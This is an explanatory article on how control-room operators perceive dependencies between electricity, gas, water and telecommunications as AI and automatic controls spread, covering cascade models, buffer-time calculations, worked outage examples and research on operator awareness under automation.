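# Operator visibility into cross-sector dependencies in AI-managed infrastructure

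## Control rooms, dependencies between sectors and situation awareness

Electricity, gas, water, telecommunications, transport and cloud computing support most other services, and each needs some of the others. Water pumps need power, power stations need fuel and often cooling water, and nearly everything needs a working data link. Separate organisations run these networks, each from its own control room, where a small team watches measurements, responds to alarms and operates equipment many kilometres away. Automatic controls have done part of this work for decades, and some operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI).

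People in a control room see their own sector in detail, but their actions, or those of an automatic system acting for them, may affect a sector that someone else runs. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a recent example in which automatic controls at data centres, the buildings full of servers behind cloud services, reacted to voltage disturbances by cutting the sites' load. Frequency and voltage on the grid then rose, and grid operators had to step in. The event stayed manageable, but its immediate cause was in customers' equipment.

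The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, is trying to prepare operators for such customers. One of its working groups published voluntary guidance in May 2026. According to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, these loads can drop or oscillate quickly enough to limit what operators can do in real time.

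A dependency is a link through which the state of one infrastructure affects another. An interdependency is a link that runs both ways, such as the one between data centres and a grid that must balance their demand. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures, within one sector or across several.

### What operators see in an electricity control room

Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, says operators must keep generation and consumption in balance at all times, because only this holds the frequency steady at 50 hertz. Operators monitor that balance through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which brings remote measurements to the control room and sends commands back. Substations report voltages, power flows and circuit breaker positions, typically every few seconds.

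Some of those readings are wrong, and some places have no sensor. A program called a state estimator therefore works out the most plausible condition of the whole grid. It starts from the relation

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of measurements and x is the state of the grid, meaning the size and phase angle of the voltage at every node. The function h gives the readings that a state x would produce, and e is measurement error. In the standard method the program searches for the x that minimises

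Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

so that a meter with a large typical error σᵢ counts for less. If too few measurements arrive, several different states fit them equally well, and that part of the grid is no longer observable. A second program, contingency analysis, takes the estimated state and recalculates the flows with one line missing, then with another, to find the single failures that would overload something else. Engineers call this the N−1 test.

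Both programs normally model only the electricity system. They represent a water pumping station as part of the megawatts that leave the grid at some node, and they don't include the level in its storage tank or the charge in a telephone exchange's batteries. An operator can therefore know a load to the nearest megawatt without knowing what it supplies.

Alarms alert operators to readings outside their limits and to breakers that have opened, although in a bad disturbance they can arrive faster than anyone can handle them. Operators have to ask somebody about anything SCADA does not measure. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, describe this communication at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Operators give switching directions by telephone. They organise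 each plan with colleagues in the room, in substations and at other companies, and one person can talk to only so many people at once.

Koster and his co-authors also held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators reasoned aloud. The operators' decisions depended on both the certainty of forecasts, which increases as real time approaches, and the time left to act, which shrinks. This is awkward for coordination between sectors, because a grid operator knows most exactly what is about to happen when there is the least time to find out how to reach the water company.

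### Four types of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four types.

- A physical dependency exists where one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power station needs the railway that delivers its coal, and the railway may need electricity for its signals.
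- A cyber dependency exists where one infrastructure needs information that another carries, as when a gas company operates a remote compressor over a telecommunications network.
- In a geographic dependency the link is a shared place. If a power cable and a fibre-optic cable cross a river on the same bridge, one fire can cut both.
- Logical dependencies work through prices, rules or human decisions. If market prices make it more profitable for a gas-fired power station to resell its gas than to burn it, the grid loses generation although every pipe and wire is intact.

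The types of dependency differ in how easily a control room could show them. A physical dependency usually involves a flow, which a meter can measure. A broken cyber link appears on the screen as missing readings, which may not reveal what has failed in the other company's network. A shared bridge doesn't affect anyone's measurements until there is a fire, so operators can know about it beforehand only from a record of what runs where. Logical links are even harder to show, because spotting one takes some knowledge of how another sector's market or rules work.

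AI can add a circular dependency between the grid and data centres. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, that electricity companies are bringing cloud computing into operational systems and so relying more on data centres. The grid then has a cyber dependency on data centres that physically depend on the grid for power. An AI tool that runs in a remote data centre is part of this loop. Whether people dealing with a power failure would lose access to the tool because of that failure depends on the data centre's backup supply and the communications links between them and the data centre.

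### Situation awareness, inside a sector and beyond it

Operators need more than the knowledge that a dependency exists. In a 1995 paper, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. NERC adopted the model in a voluntary guideline, *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017).

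Suppose a grid operator must disconnect a district to protect an overloaded line, and the district contains a water pumping station and several mobile-phone masts.

| Level | Question about the grid | Question about other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which line is above its limit, and which breakers are open? | Does this circuit feed the pumping station, and does the station have backup power today? |
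| Comprehension | How serious is the overload, and how much load must go? | Is the water tank full enough for the loss of the pumps not to matter yet? |
| Projection | If this line trips, which one overloads next? | When will water pressure fall, and will the masts' batteries outlast the outage? |

SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis are designed for the grid questions. The other questions depend largely on buffer time, the period for which a service keeps running after it loses a supply, and the water and telephone companies hold that information. A dependency map, which records which assets or services rely on which others, could show whether the circuit feeds the pumping station. Unless the map carries live data, it cannot show the level in the tank this afternoon, and any projection made without that figure is a guess.

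The NERC guideline contains a good question for this purpose: "How does what I'm doing affect them?" By "them", NERC meant other grid organisations. It sets out detailed duties for transmission operators, generator operators, the balancing authorities that match supply to demand, and the reliability coordinators that watch over wider areas. NERC also matches duties to Endsley's levels. For example, spotting an overloaded facility takes perception, while preventing a cascading outage takes all three levels.

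Very few of these duties concern anything outside electricity. Operators should follow the weather, reliability coordinators should also pass on information about geomagnetic disturbances and about cyber and physical attacks, and generator operators should check that they have fuel for today and tomorrow. The duties by role do not include monitoring the condition of water supplies or public telecommunications networks. When NERC describes good corrective action, it asks operators to consider possible harm to the bulk electric system, which is the high-voltage grid. That limit is natural for a body responsible for the grid, but an operator could carry out every duty on the list and still cut off power to the pumping station without knowing it.

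### When the tools themselves fail

NERC's guideline mostly concerns normal operation, in which measurements arrive, programs run and colleagues answer the telephone. In degraded operation, some equipment, data, communications or automation is lost or unreliable. The guideline tells operators to monitor the status of tools such as contingency analysis and alarm management, but it assumes that the support functions behind those tools, including SCADA and IT, are available.

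That assumption matters a good deal for dependencies between sectors, because a failure in another sector can remove the operators' means of seeing it. If one telecommunications network carries both the SCADA readings and the operators' calls, its failure deprives operators of both the grid readings and their usual way of checking them. Old readings may stay on the screen, and unless the display marks them as old, operators cannot tell a frozen value from a steady one.

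### From advice to automatic control

Automation can also fail, and the consequences depend on how much of the job it was doing. In decision support, software advises while a person decides and acts. In closed-loop control, the automation acts by itself and people supervise it. Closed-loop control is much older than AI. For example, protective relays, which disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, have always worked without operator input.

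*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. Stewart and colleagues mention hybrids in which a neural network proposes a control action and a physics-based program checks it before it is carried out.

Swissgrid's "Optimizer" has moved from decision support to fully automatic operation. It is used for control energy, the power that Swissgrid calls on at short notice when generation and consumption diverge. The tool grew out of several master's theses. Control-room staff were sceptical at first and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025 the company put a fully automatic version into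 operation, which works out how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results.

The low usage was an argument for automating, since advice is of little help if nobody has time to read it. But automating also changed what operators need from their displays. Operators who supervise the system, rather than choosing offers themselves, have to reconstruct afterwards why an offer was chosen. People who supervise automation can also find it hard to notice a failure and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

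### AI in control rooms at the end of 2026

How much AI is in control rooms depends partly on how AI is defined. Stewart and her colleagues use the definition in United States law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes both demand forecasting systems and Swissgrid's autopilot.

The best-documented advisory tool is TenneT's GridOptions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, while Koster and colleagues call it "one of the first". Jan Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote both papers. TenneT started its Control Room of the Future programme to develop tools that it could not buy. *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions*, the paper that presents the tool, lists congestion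 (lines at or near their limits) as one of the main risks that prompted the programme.

GridOptions suggests ways to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It uses quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for a set of good but different solutions instead of a single best one. Operators see evidence for and against each option, which should make them less likely to accept advice blindly or ignore it. Information still flows only from the software to the operator. Koster and colleagues have designed a version in which operators could set constraints and ask for new solutions. Its three panels show congestion forecasts, the chosen strategies and the management of repeated runs, so even the planned interface covers only the grid.

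Other grid companies are working on the same problem. Topology optimisation, the family to which GridOptions belongs, reroutes power by changing how lines connect inside substations. Grid companies like it because they would otherwise have to pay power stations to change their output. Congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), and operational planners at two European transmission operators are testing the optimiser in that paper. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found such tools partially developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. The 13 include operators with basic optimisers, so they do not all have AI systems. Some new tools are not AI. TenneT's latest analysis platform, ReFlow,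 speeds up standard security calculations at least tenfold, and IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) presents it simply as faster software.

American documents show a similar mixture of routine forecasting and cautious trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT lists uses of machine learning in planning and operations and argues that it can give operators faster recommendations in critical moments. Stewart and her colleagues report that California's grid operator is piloting an AI assistant for outage management, where staff otherwise sort through large numbers of free-text outage reports by hand. They also describe a closed-loop system at Entergy Louisiana that had reportedly prevented 536 outages by rerouting power and isolating faults. Part of that system, though, predicts which transformers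 will fail so that the company can replace them, which is closer to maintenance planning than to automatic control. Stewart and her colleagues judge that companies are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation.

Further work on AI for grid operations has not yet reached deployment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will test AI for grid operators in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Several of the 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 also concern grid operations, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

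Uneven adoption of AI may also create a visibility problem. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more grid operators received AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to them. The simulations covered only one sector, whose operators share a trade. A water or telecommunications company would probably have less information to interpret the effects of the same actions, although the simulations did not test this.

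Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the Swiss Federal Railways' control system, which monitors trains in real time and offers routing options. Traditional systems of this kind rely mostly on operations research, though interest in machine learning is growing. Much of the work on AI agents that reschedule trains is done in simulators. In air traffic management, people still have final responsibility, and some automated tools work days ahead, when staff have time to review a recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared electricity, rail and air traffic and found that the decisions had a lot in common, but their impacts were specific to each sector. Such a comparison can help designers borrow ideas from other sectors, but how a decision in one sector changes conditions in another is a separate question.

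Even officials lack an inventory of AI use in gas and water systems. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to investigate whether companies use AI to help manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). The attorney general said he knew that utilities were using AI, but WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the extent is not public. The many examples from electricity are not evidence that gas, water, telecommunications or cloud operators use less AI.

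New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities in September 2026 to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). These reports can show where utilities use AI, but it is harder to find out what a system did at a particular time. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Such a utility would struggle to explain the system's actions to its own operators, let alone to a control room in another sector.

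## Theory: how a disturbance travels from one sector to another

An operator needs some model of how effects pass between the power and water networks, even if only a rule of thumb, to judge how a switching action will affect the water supply. Researchers have built formal models of these effects since about 2000. Input-output models treat each sector as one unit and estimate how far its service falls. Coupled-network models represent individual sites and test whether the combined network stays connected. Dependency-rule models track particular pieces of equipment, including equipment that only partly works, and a few also account for batteries and tanks running down. The evidence for all of these models comes mostly from calculation and simulation, because researchers cannot black out a region to test them.

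### Each sector as a single number

The engineers Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced the inoperability input-output model in 2001. It describes each sector by its inoperability, which is 0 when the sector works normally and 1 when it has stopped. One equation links the sectors:

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the inoperability of each sector, and c lists the losses that come from outside, such as storm damage or a controller's decision to disconnect something. Each entry aᵢⱼ of the matrix A gives how strongly inoperability in sector j affects sector i.

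Suppose that power depends on telecommunications with a weight of 0.4, that telecommunications depend on power with a weight of 0.5, and that an accident directly removes 0.2 of the power service. Then

qₚ = 0.4qₜ + 0.2

qₜ = 0.5qₚ

Substituting the expression for qₜ into the power equation gives qₚ = 0.2qₚ + 0.2, so qₚ = 0.25 and qₜ = 0.125. Telecommunications lose 12.5% of their service although nothing in their own network broke, and the feedback from telecommunications raises the power loss from 20% to 25%.

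*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a step-by-step version that reaches the same answer. Power loses 0.2, which causes telecommunications to lose 0.1, which raises the power loss to 0.24, and so on in shrinking steps. With two sectors, the steps shrink only if the product of the two weights is less than 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.9 meet this condition, but the same accident would then cause losses of 0.71 in power and 0.64 in telecommunications. If both weights were just 0.05 higher, the formula would put the power loss above 100%, so a small error in estimating two strong dependencies can cause a large error in the predicted losses.

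The model can give an operator a rough idea of which sectors a large power loss will hurt most. It does not represent location or time, since its steps are rounds of calculation, not hours. Cimellaro, Zamani Noori and colleagues (2016), in *Resilience of Critical Structures, Infrastructure, and Communities*, criticise adding up all the inoperabilities into one score for the system, because the total does not describe conditions at the places that matter. In the example, the total is 0.375 whether or not the hospital has electricity.

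Whether the model is new is also disputed. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) describes an argument by Erik Dietzenbacher and Ronald Miller, who showed that you get inoperability by taking Wassily Leontief's much older model of trade between industries and dividing each industry's lost output by its normal output. This matters when analysts take the weights from trade data, because those weights measure purchases, and a phone company may spend little on electricity but be unable to run without it.

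### Sudden collapse in coupled networks

Coupled-network models represent each sector as a network of sites rather than a single number. The best-known result comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2010). They modelled a power network and a communications network with equal numbers of nodes, in which each power node depends on one communications node and vice versa.

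The cascade starts when some power nodes fail at random, which stops their partners in the communications network. The failures also cut the power network into fragments, and the model assumes that only nodes in the largest fragment keep working. Every node outside it stops, and so does its partner. These losses fragment the communications network, which stops more power nodes. The process ends when the same set of partners survives in both networks, or when almost no nodes survive.

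Buldyrev and his co-authors calculated the exact breaking point for networks with links placed at random. If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a large working cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed, because the survival threshold is 1/4 of the nodes. For the coupled pair, the threshold is 2.4554/4, or about 61%, so the pair collapses once 39% of nodes have failed.

The coupled pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network, whose working cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast. Just before the threshold, the coupled pair's working cluster still contains about 31% of all the original nodes, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves practically none.

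In the coupled model, where a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner, networks broke sooner under random failures if their hubs had many more links than their minor nodes. This reverses the familiar design advice for a single network, which survives random failures better if a few hubs have very many links.

If real infrastructure behaved like this, an operator could not rely on a gauge of the percentage of sites in service, because the last reading before a collapse might look tolerable. In the model, cascades take more rounds to die out near the threshold, which might serve as a warning sign. But the model makes two important simplifications. Its nodes have no megawatts, batteries or local controls, and a node always stops as soon as it loses a partner.

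### Where electricity flows, and what communications are for

When a substation fails, power redistributes over every remaining path according to the laws of electric circuits, and may overload a line hundreds of kilometres away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much can be learned about this from a map of connections alone. They removed up to ten nodes at a time from each of 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, with 29,261 nodes between them, and from a standard test grid. They then compared measures based on the map with the size of the blackout in a simulation that recalculated power flows and tripped overloaded lines.

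Connectivity loss, one of the map-based measures, is the number of generators a typical node can no longer reach. Across all the simulations in the 40 areas, its correlation with blackout size was 0.477, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by under 10% caused very large blackouts. The nodes that were most dangerous to lose also differed between measures. In the power-flow simulation, they were the nodes carrying the most power. Removing ten of them blacked out 72% of load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes.

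This study covered only one sector, and it doesn't refute the mathematics of Buldyrev and his colleagues. But it shows that a dependency map that shows connections but not flows can mislead operators even within the sector that produced it, because losing a few connections can still cause a large blackout.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, went further by simulating power flows and communications together. They took a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid, copied its layout to make a communications network, and rewired 10% of the copy's links. After each simulated minute, a control centre gathered readings from every node it could still reach, calculated the smallest cuts in load and generation that would relieve overloaded lines, and sent the orders. The team varied the share of grid nodes with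 a communications link. At each setting, they ran 1,000 trials, each knocking out a random 5% of the nodes, and recorded how often the grid still served at least half of its demand.

More coupling made the grid steadily more robust if the communications nodes kept working whatever happened to the grid. It also did so when a communications node failed with a probability equal to the share of load lost at its site, as it might with limited batteries. Coupling did harm only when a failed communications node also tripped the generators and loads at its site, a case Korkali and colleagues regard as unrealistic. When they ran Buldyrev's model on the same networks, coupling always reduced robustness.

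The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a power site loses its data link. In Buldyrev's model the site fails, while in the more favourable Polish simulations it keeps running under its local controls and the control centre merely can't monitor it. Korkali and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 2003, in which communications failures slowed the restoration rather than spreading the outage. I think their assumption is closer to how grids work, but the benefit they found also depends on a control centre that makes the best possible choice every minute, so a slow or mistaken operator would benefit less from the same link.

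*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that raising the interconnection between two networks from a very low level cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the neighbour could absorb extra load. Beyond a certain point, more interconnection raised the risk again. The networks in that study came from power grids, so the result applies to grids that share load and is only weak evidence about a grid and a water company.

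### Equipment that partly works

Operators rarely want to know whether "telecommunications" will survive. They want to know whether a particular substation will keep reporting, and dependency-rule models are closer to that need. *On the Entity Hardening Problem in Multi-layered Interdependent Networks* (2014) gives a small example of such a rule:

b₁ ← a₁a₃ + a₂

The implicative interdependency model, which shares the abbreviation IIM with the inoperability model, uses rules to describe what each component needs in order to work. For example, the communications node b₁ works if power nodes a₁ and a₃ both work, or if a₂ does. *On Hardening Problems in Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2017) gives a rule for a control centre, which needs incoming data as well as electricity from either the grid or a battery. Given enough such rules, a computer can work out what will stop next after any set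 of failures.

The basic version has only two states, working and failed. *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) adds a third state for partial operation. In its Modified Implicative Interdependency Model (MIIM), an item has the value 2 when it works fully, 1 when it works at a reduced level and 0 when it has failed. An item that needs all of its inputs takes the lowest of their values, and an item with alternative inputs takes the highest. An item that pools its inputs, such as a data hub that collects readings from many substations, takes their value if they are all the same and 1 if they differ.

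The extra state changes which readings the model predicts the operator will see. Roy and colleagues simulated an attack on one substation in a small test grid. Under the two-state rules, a data hub failed completely because one of its substations had stopped reporting, and the control centre lost SCADA readings from two or four other nodes, depending on the communications design. Under the three-state rules, the hub dropped to state 1 and passed on all the other readings. In a larger test grid with 118 nodes, damage to one substation removed SCADA readings from three nodes in the two-state model and from one node in MIIM. A designer who used the two-state model would plan for a much larger loss of readings than the same event should cause.

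Two studies from 2026 used MIIM on the same 118-node grid. Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, based four storm and disaster scenarios on American outage records. Each scenario began with damage to between 68 and 158 items, consisting of a cluster of substations and the communications equipment beside them. The disturbance then spread through dependencies to another 18 to 25 items, and every cascade ended within three update steps. The scenario with the least initial damage had the most knock-on effects, so an operator could not have estimated them from the size of the initial damage.

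Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, simulated failures that began at power nodes. In the high-impact scenarios, though, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power nodes, so an operator watching only the electrical diagram would have missed many of the failures. Ganbold and colleagues also ranked equipment by how much protecting it would limit the simulated cascades. Twelve of their top 15 items were also in the top 15 when ranked by network position alone, but only two held the same place in both rankings.

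These figures describe a test grid with an invented communications network, and the update steps do not correspond to minutes or hours. The communications layer in MIIM, like the one in the Polish simulations, represents the grid company's own data network. The studies therefore show effects between two technical systems that one company may run, with one set of records. They do not test effects between a grid operator and a separate telecommunications or water company.

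*Identification and Mitigation of False Data Injection* (2021) points out that a fully operational communications device can still pass on false readings after an attack, which MIIM would not register. The paper adds a fourth state to distinguish "reduced by false data" from "reduced because something it depends on has failed". This distinction matters for a display because an operator might notice the gap left by missing data, but false data leaves no such gap.

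### Adding a clock

MIIM treats a substation battery as an alternative supply with no charge level, so an undamaged battery keeps the communications equipment running forever. Cimellaro and colleagues account for backups running out in a modified inoperability model. They give each way of supplying a service its own layer, with the normal supply at the top and backups below, and calculate the probability that each layer is in use. The remaining probability measures the lost capacity. Each backup can also have an "autonomy", the time until its fuel or charge runs out. Their test case was the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where the earthquake cut the outside power supply, diesel generators took over, and the tsunami then disabled most of them by flooding their switchgear.

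For a simple case, an operator could do the calculation by hand. Buffer time is the usable store divided by the net rate at which the service drains it. If service i cannot run without supply j, the time at which i fails is

Tᵢ = min (Tⱼ + Bᵢⱼ)

where Tⱼ is the time at which supply j fails, Bᵢⱼ is the buffer that covers the loss of j, and the minimum runs over all the supplies that i needs. If two supplies are full alternatives, the service lasts until the later of the two times. Buffers in a chain add up: a hospital with a three-hour rooftop tank runs dry three hours after the town's reservoir does.

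In an invented example, an automatic controller disconnects a substation carrying 50 megawatts (MW) to relieve an overloaded line. The substation supplies a gas compressor, a mobile-phone cell site and a water pumping station.

- The compressor stops at once. The pipeline beyond it holds enough gas to run a 200 MW power plant, elsewhere on the grid, for 2 hours.
- The cell site has 8 kilowatt-hours in its battery and draws 2 kilowatts, so it lasts 4 hours. It also carries the water company's telemetry, the remote readings from the reservoir.
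- The pumps stop at once. The reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres and the town uses 1,000 an hour, so it empties after 6 hours.

Assume that consumption stays constant and nobody reconnects anything.

| Hours elapsed | What happens | Grid operator's screen | Water operator's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compressor and pumps stop | Breaker open, 50 MW less load | Pumps off, 6,000 m³ |
| 2 | Power plant runs out of gas | 200 MW of generation lost | 4,000 m³ |
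| 4 | Cell site and telemetry fail | No change | 2,000 m³, the last reading |
| 6 | Reservoir empties | No change | Still 2,000 m³ |

For four hours the water operators can watch the reservoir level fall, and they might send a mobile generator or telephone the grid company. After that the reading may freeze, making the reservoir appear steady at a third full. The grid operators never see the reservoir level. To them, shedding load appears to have worked for two hours, until the grid loses four times as much generation as the load it shed. The disturbance travels from power to gas and back to power, in the kind of loop that formed in Texas in 2021.

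A dependency map with buffer times could have shown the grid operator three deadlines at the moment of disconnection: 2 hours for the plant, 4 hours for the cell site and 6 hours for the reservoir. Calculating them would require the dependency links, the size of each store and its current rate of use, but no sophisticated model.

### What a missing link does to the display

If the map omits only the link between the substation and the gas compressor, the display still lists the cell site at 4 hours and the reservoir at 6. Both figures are correct, but the operators conclude that they have 4 hours to restore the supply, when they have 2.

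Suppose a crew can fix the overloaded line in 3 hours. The plant will have been down for an hour by then, but operators using the incomplete map will expect the repair to finish an hour before anything serious happens. They may therefore turn down a faster, more expensive option that would have kept the plant running.

When the plant stops at hour 2, nothing on the display connects the event to the substation. It looks like a separate breakdown, and the natural response is to call the plant, find replacement generation or shed more load. If the controller sheds load again, it may disconnect another compressor that the map does not show. Until the plant stops, the contingency analysis still counts 200 MW of generation that is already certain to be lost. The operators could not learn this from the map, but the plant's staff would see their gas pressure falling and might call the control room.

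The direction of the error is also predictable. Leaving out a supply that a service needs makes its calculated failure time later or leaves it unchanged, because the minimum is taken over fewer supplies, so any error makes the display too optimistic. Leaving out a backup makes the calculated failure time too early. Operators would discover missing backups through false warnings, but they would get no sign of a missing requirement until something failed.

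In the inoperability model, if an analyst forgets that power depends on telecommunications and sets the weight of 0.4 to zero, the results fall from 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.2 and 0.1, each a fifth too low. But in the timed example, the same sort of omission removes the most urgent item from the list. Detailed models are more useful to an operator but also more sensitive to omissions, and *On the Entity Hardening Problem* names accurate formulation of the rules as a primary consideration in using such a model.

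Some links are missing from dependency maps because the mapmakers did not think to include the system at the other end. *6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) notes that mobile networks rely on satellite navigation systems for precise timing, which creates vulnerabilities that can affect several sectors. A map that records only links between companies could show two sectors as independent although both need the same satellite signal. Most diagrams show no line both where someone checked and found no dependency and where nobody has recorded one. Because the records, interviews and inspections used to make a map may be incomplete, a display ought to distinguish these two cases.

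### Why a controller can do its job and still cause harm

The controller in the example need not have malfunctioned. Suppose it could have relieved the line by disconnecting either this substation, with 50 MW of load, or another with 55 MW of load from homes and offices. A controller that minimises disconnected load will always choose the first substation, which is the correct choice by that measure.

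The optimiser in the study by Korkali and colleagues has a goal of this type, minimising the total load shed plus a heavily weighted sum of the remaining overloads. Neither term includes reservoir levels, so the result is the same whether a reservoir is full or empty. In their middle case, the optimiser also leaves out the load and generation at any node that the control centre can no longer reach. It ignores the limits on lines there too, unless it can read them from the other end, so conditions at such a node could get worse without changing the calculation.

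Power-sector goals are normal in this field. Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues (2025) report in *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* that software that reroutes power by opening and closing switches is usually designed to keep switching operations, operating cost or power losses low. They also note that some optimisers for scheduling repair crews assume full observability and known damage. Both assumptions would be doubtful in the example after hour 4.

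A long buffer can also make a harmful action look harmless by delaying the damage until after the period being evaluated. Losing the gas-fired plant harms the power sector itself, but a controller that looks ahead 30 minutes will not count that harm. Korkali and colleagues simulated at most 30 minutes in each run, which is reasonable for studying overloads, but every buffer in the example lasts longer than that.

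The problem arises with or without AI. It applies equally to a fixed rule for shedding load, a conventional optimiser and a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. If neither the reward nor the data reflects the reservoir, more training will make such a system better at relieving lines but will not teach it to protect the water supply. A language model acting as an adviser might supply the general fact that pumping stations need electricity, but it would need the same map as everyone else to identify this substation as feeding one.

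One remedy is to add the other sectors' losses to the controller's goal, but then somebody has to decide how many megawatt-hours an hour without water is worth. Another is to forbid the controller to disconnect listed circuits. A ban is simpler and easier for operators to check, but each protected circuit leaves the controller with less load to shed, and any compressor missing from the map will also be missing from the list. If only the 5 MW difference between the two substations were at stake, I doubt anyone who saw the three deadlines would choose the one with the compressor.

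### Measurements that would expose the hidden costs

Either remedy works better with live data, and the example needs surprisingly little of it.

| Hidden effect | Measurements | What operators could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Gas shortage at the power plant | Compressor status, pipeline pressure, the plant's gas use | Hours until the plant stops |
| Loss of the cell site | Battery charge and power draw | Hours of coverage and telemetry left |
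| Empty reservoir | Level, pump status, outflow | Hours until taps run dry |
| Frozen readings | Time stamp on each value, status of the data link | Whether the level on the screen is current |

A grid company could fill in the three deadlines if the gas, telephone and water companies each told it how many hours of service they had left without grid power. It would not need all their raw readings, which they may have good reasons not to share. The hours would have to be current, because the battery that lasts 4 hours when full lasts 2 if an outage earlier in the day has half drained it.

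Operators depend on the data's route as much as on the sensor. In the example, the reservoir's level gauge may still be working at hour 5, but its readings pass through a cell site that lost power in the same event. A second path that does not rely on the disconnected substation would keep the reservoir observable.

Without a second path, the water operators can still estimate when the reservoir will be empty. They know it held 2,000 cubic metres at hour 4 and the town normally uses 1,000 an hour, so they expect it to last until hour 6. But if people fill their baths when they hear about the outage, consumption might rise to 1,500 cubic metres an hour, and the reservoir would be empty at 5 hours 20 minutes. A flow meter on the outlet, reporting over a line that still works, would show the increase.

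## Experiments on operator awareness under automation and AI advice

A flow meter on the reservoir's outlet helps only if somebody notices the reading and works out what it means for the next few hours. Researchers have studied for decades how well people do this while a machine runs the process. Much of that work takes up Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make its human problems worse.

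### Harder tasks and less practice

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Bainbridge argued that taking over from automation is difficult partly because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a screen, an expert can end up controlling the process like a beginner. She also noted that failures tend to come when the process is behaving oddly, so the person who takes over needs more skill than usual.

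An operator who takes over from failed automation also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was going on. An operator who has to take over in a hurry gets no such preparation.

Monitoring is also hard, because even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms stop working. If the computer works faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Similarly, the controller in the earlier example kept the grid looking healthy for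 two hours while a power plant was running out of gas.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that sounded absurd, giving them simulator practice. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

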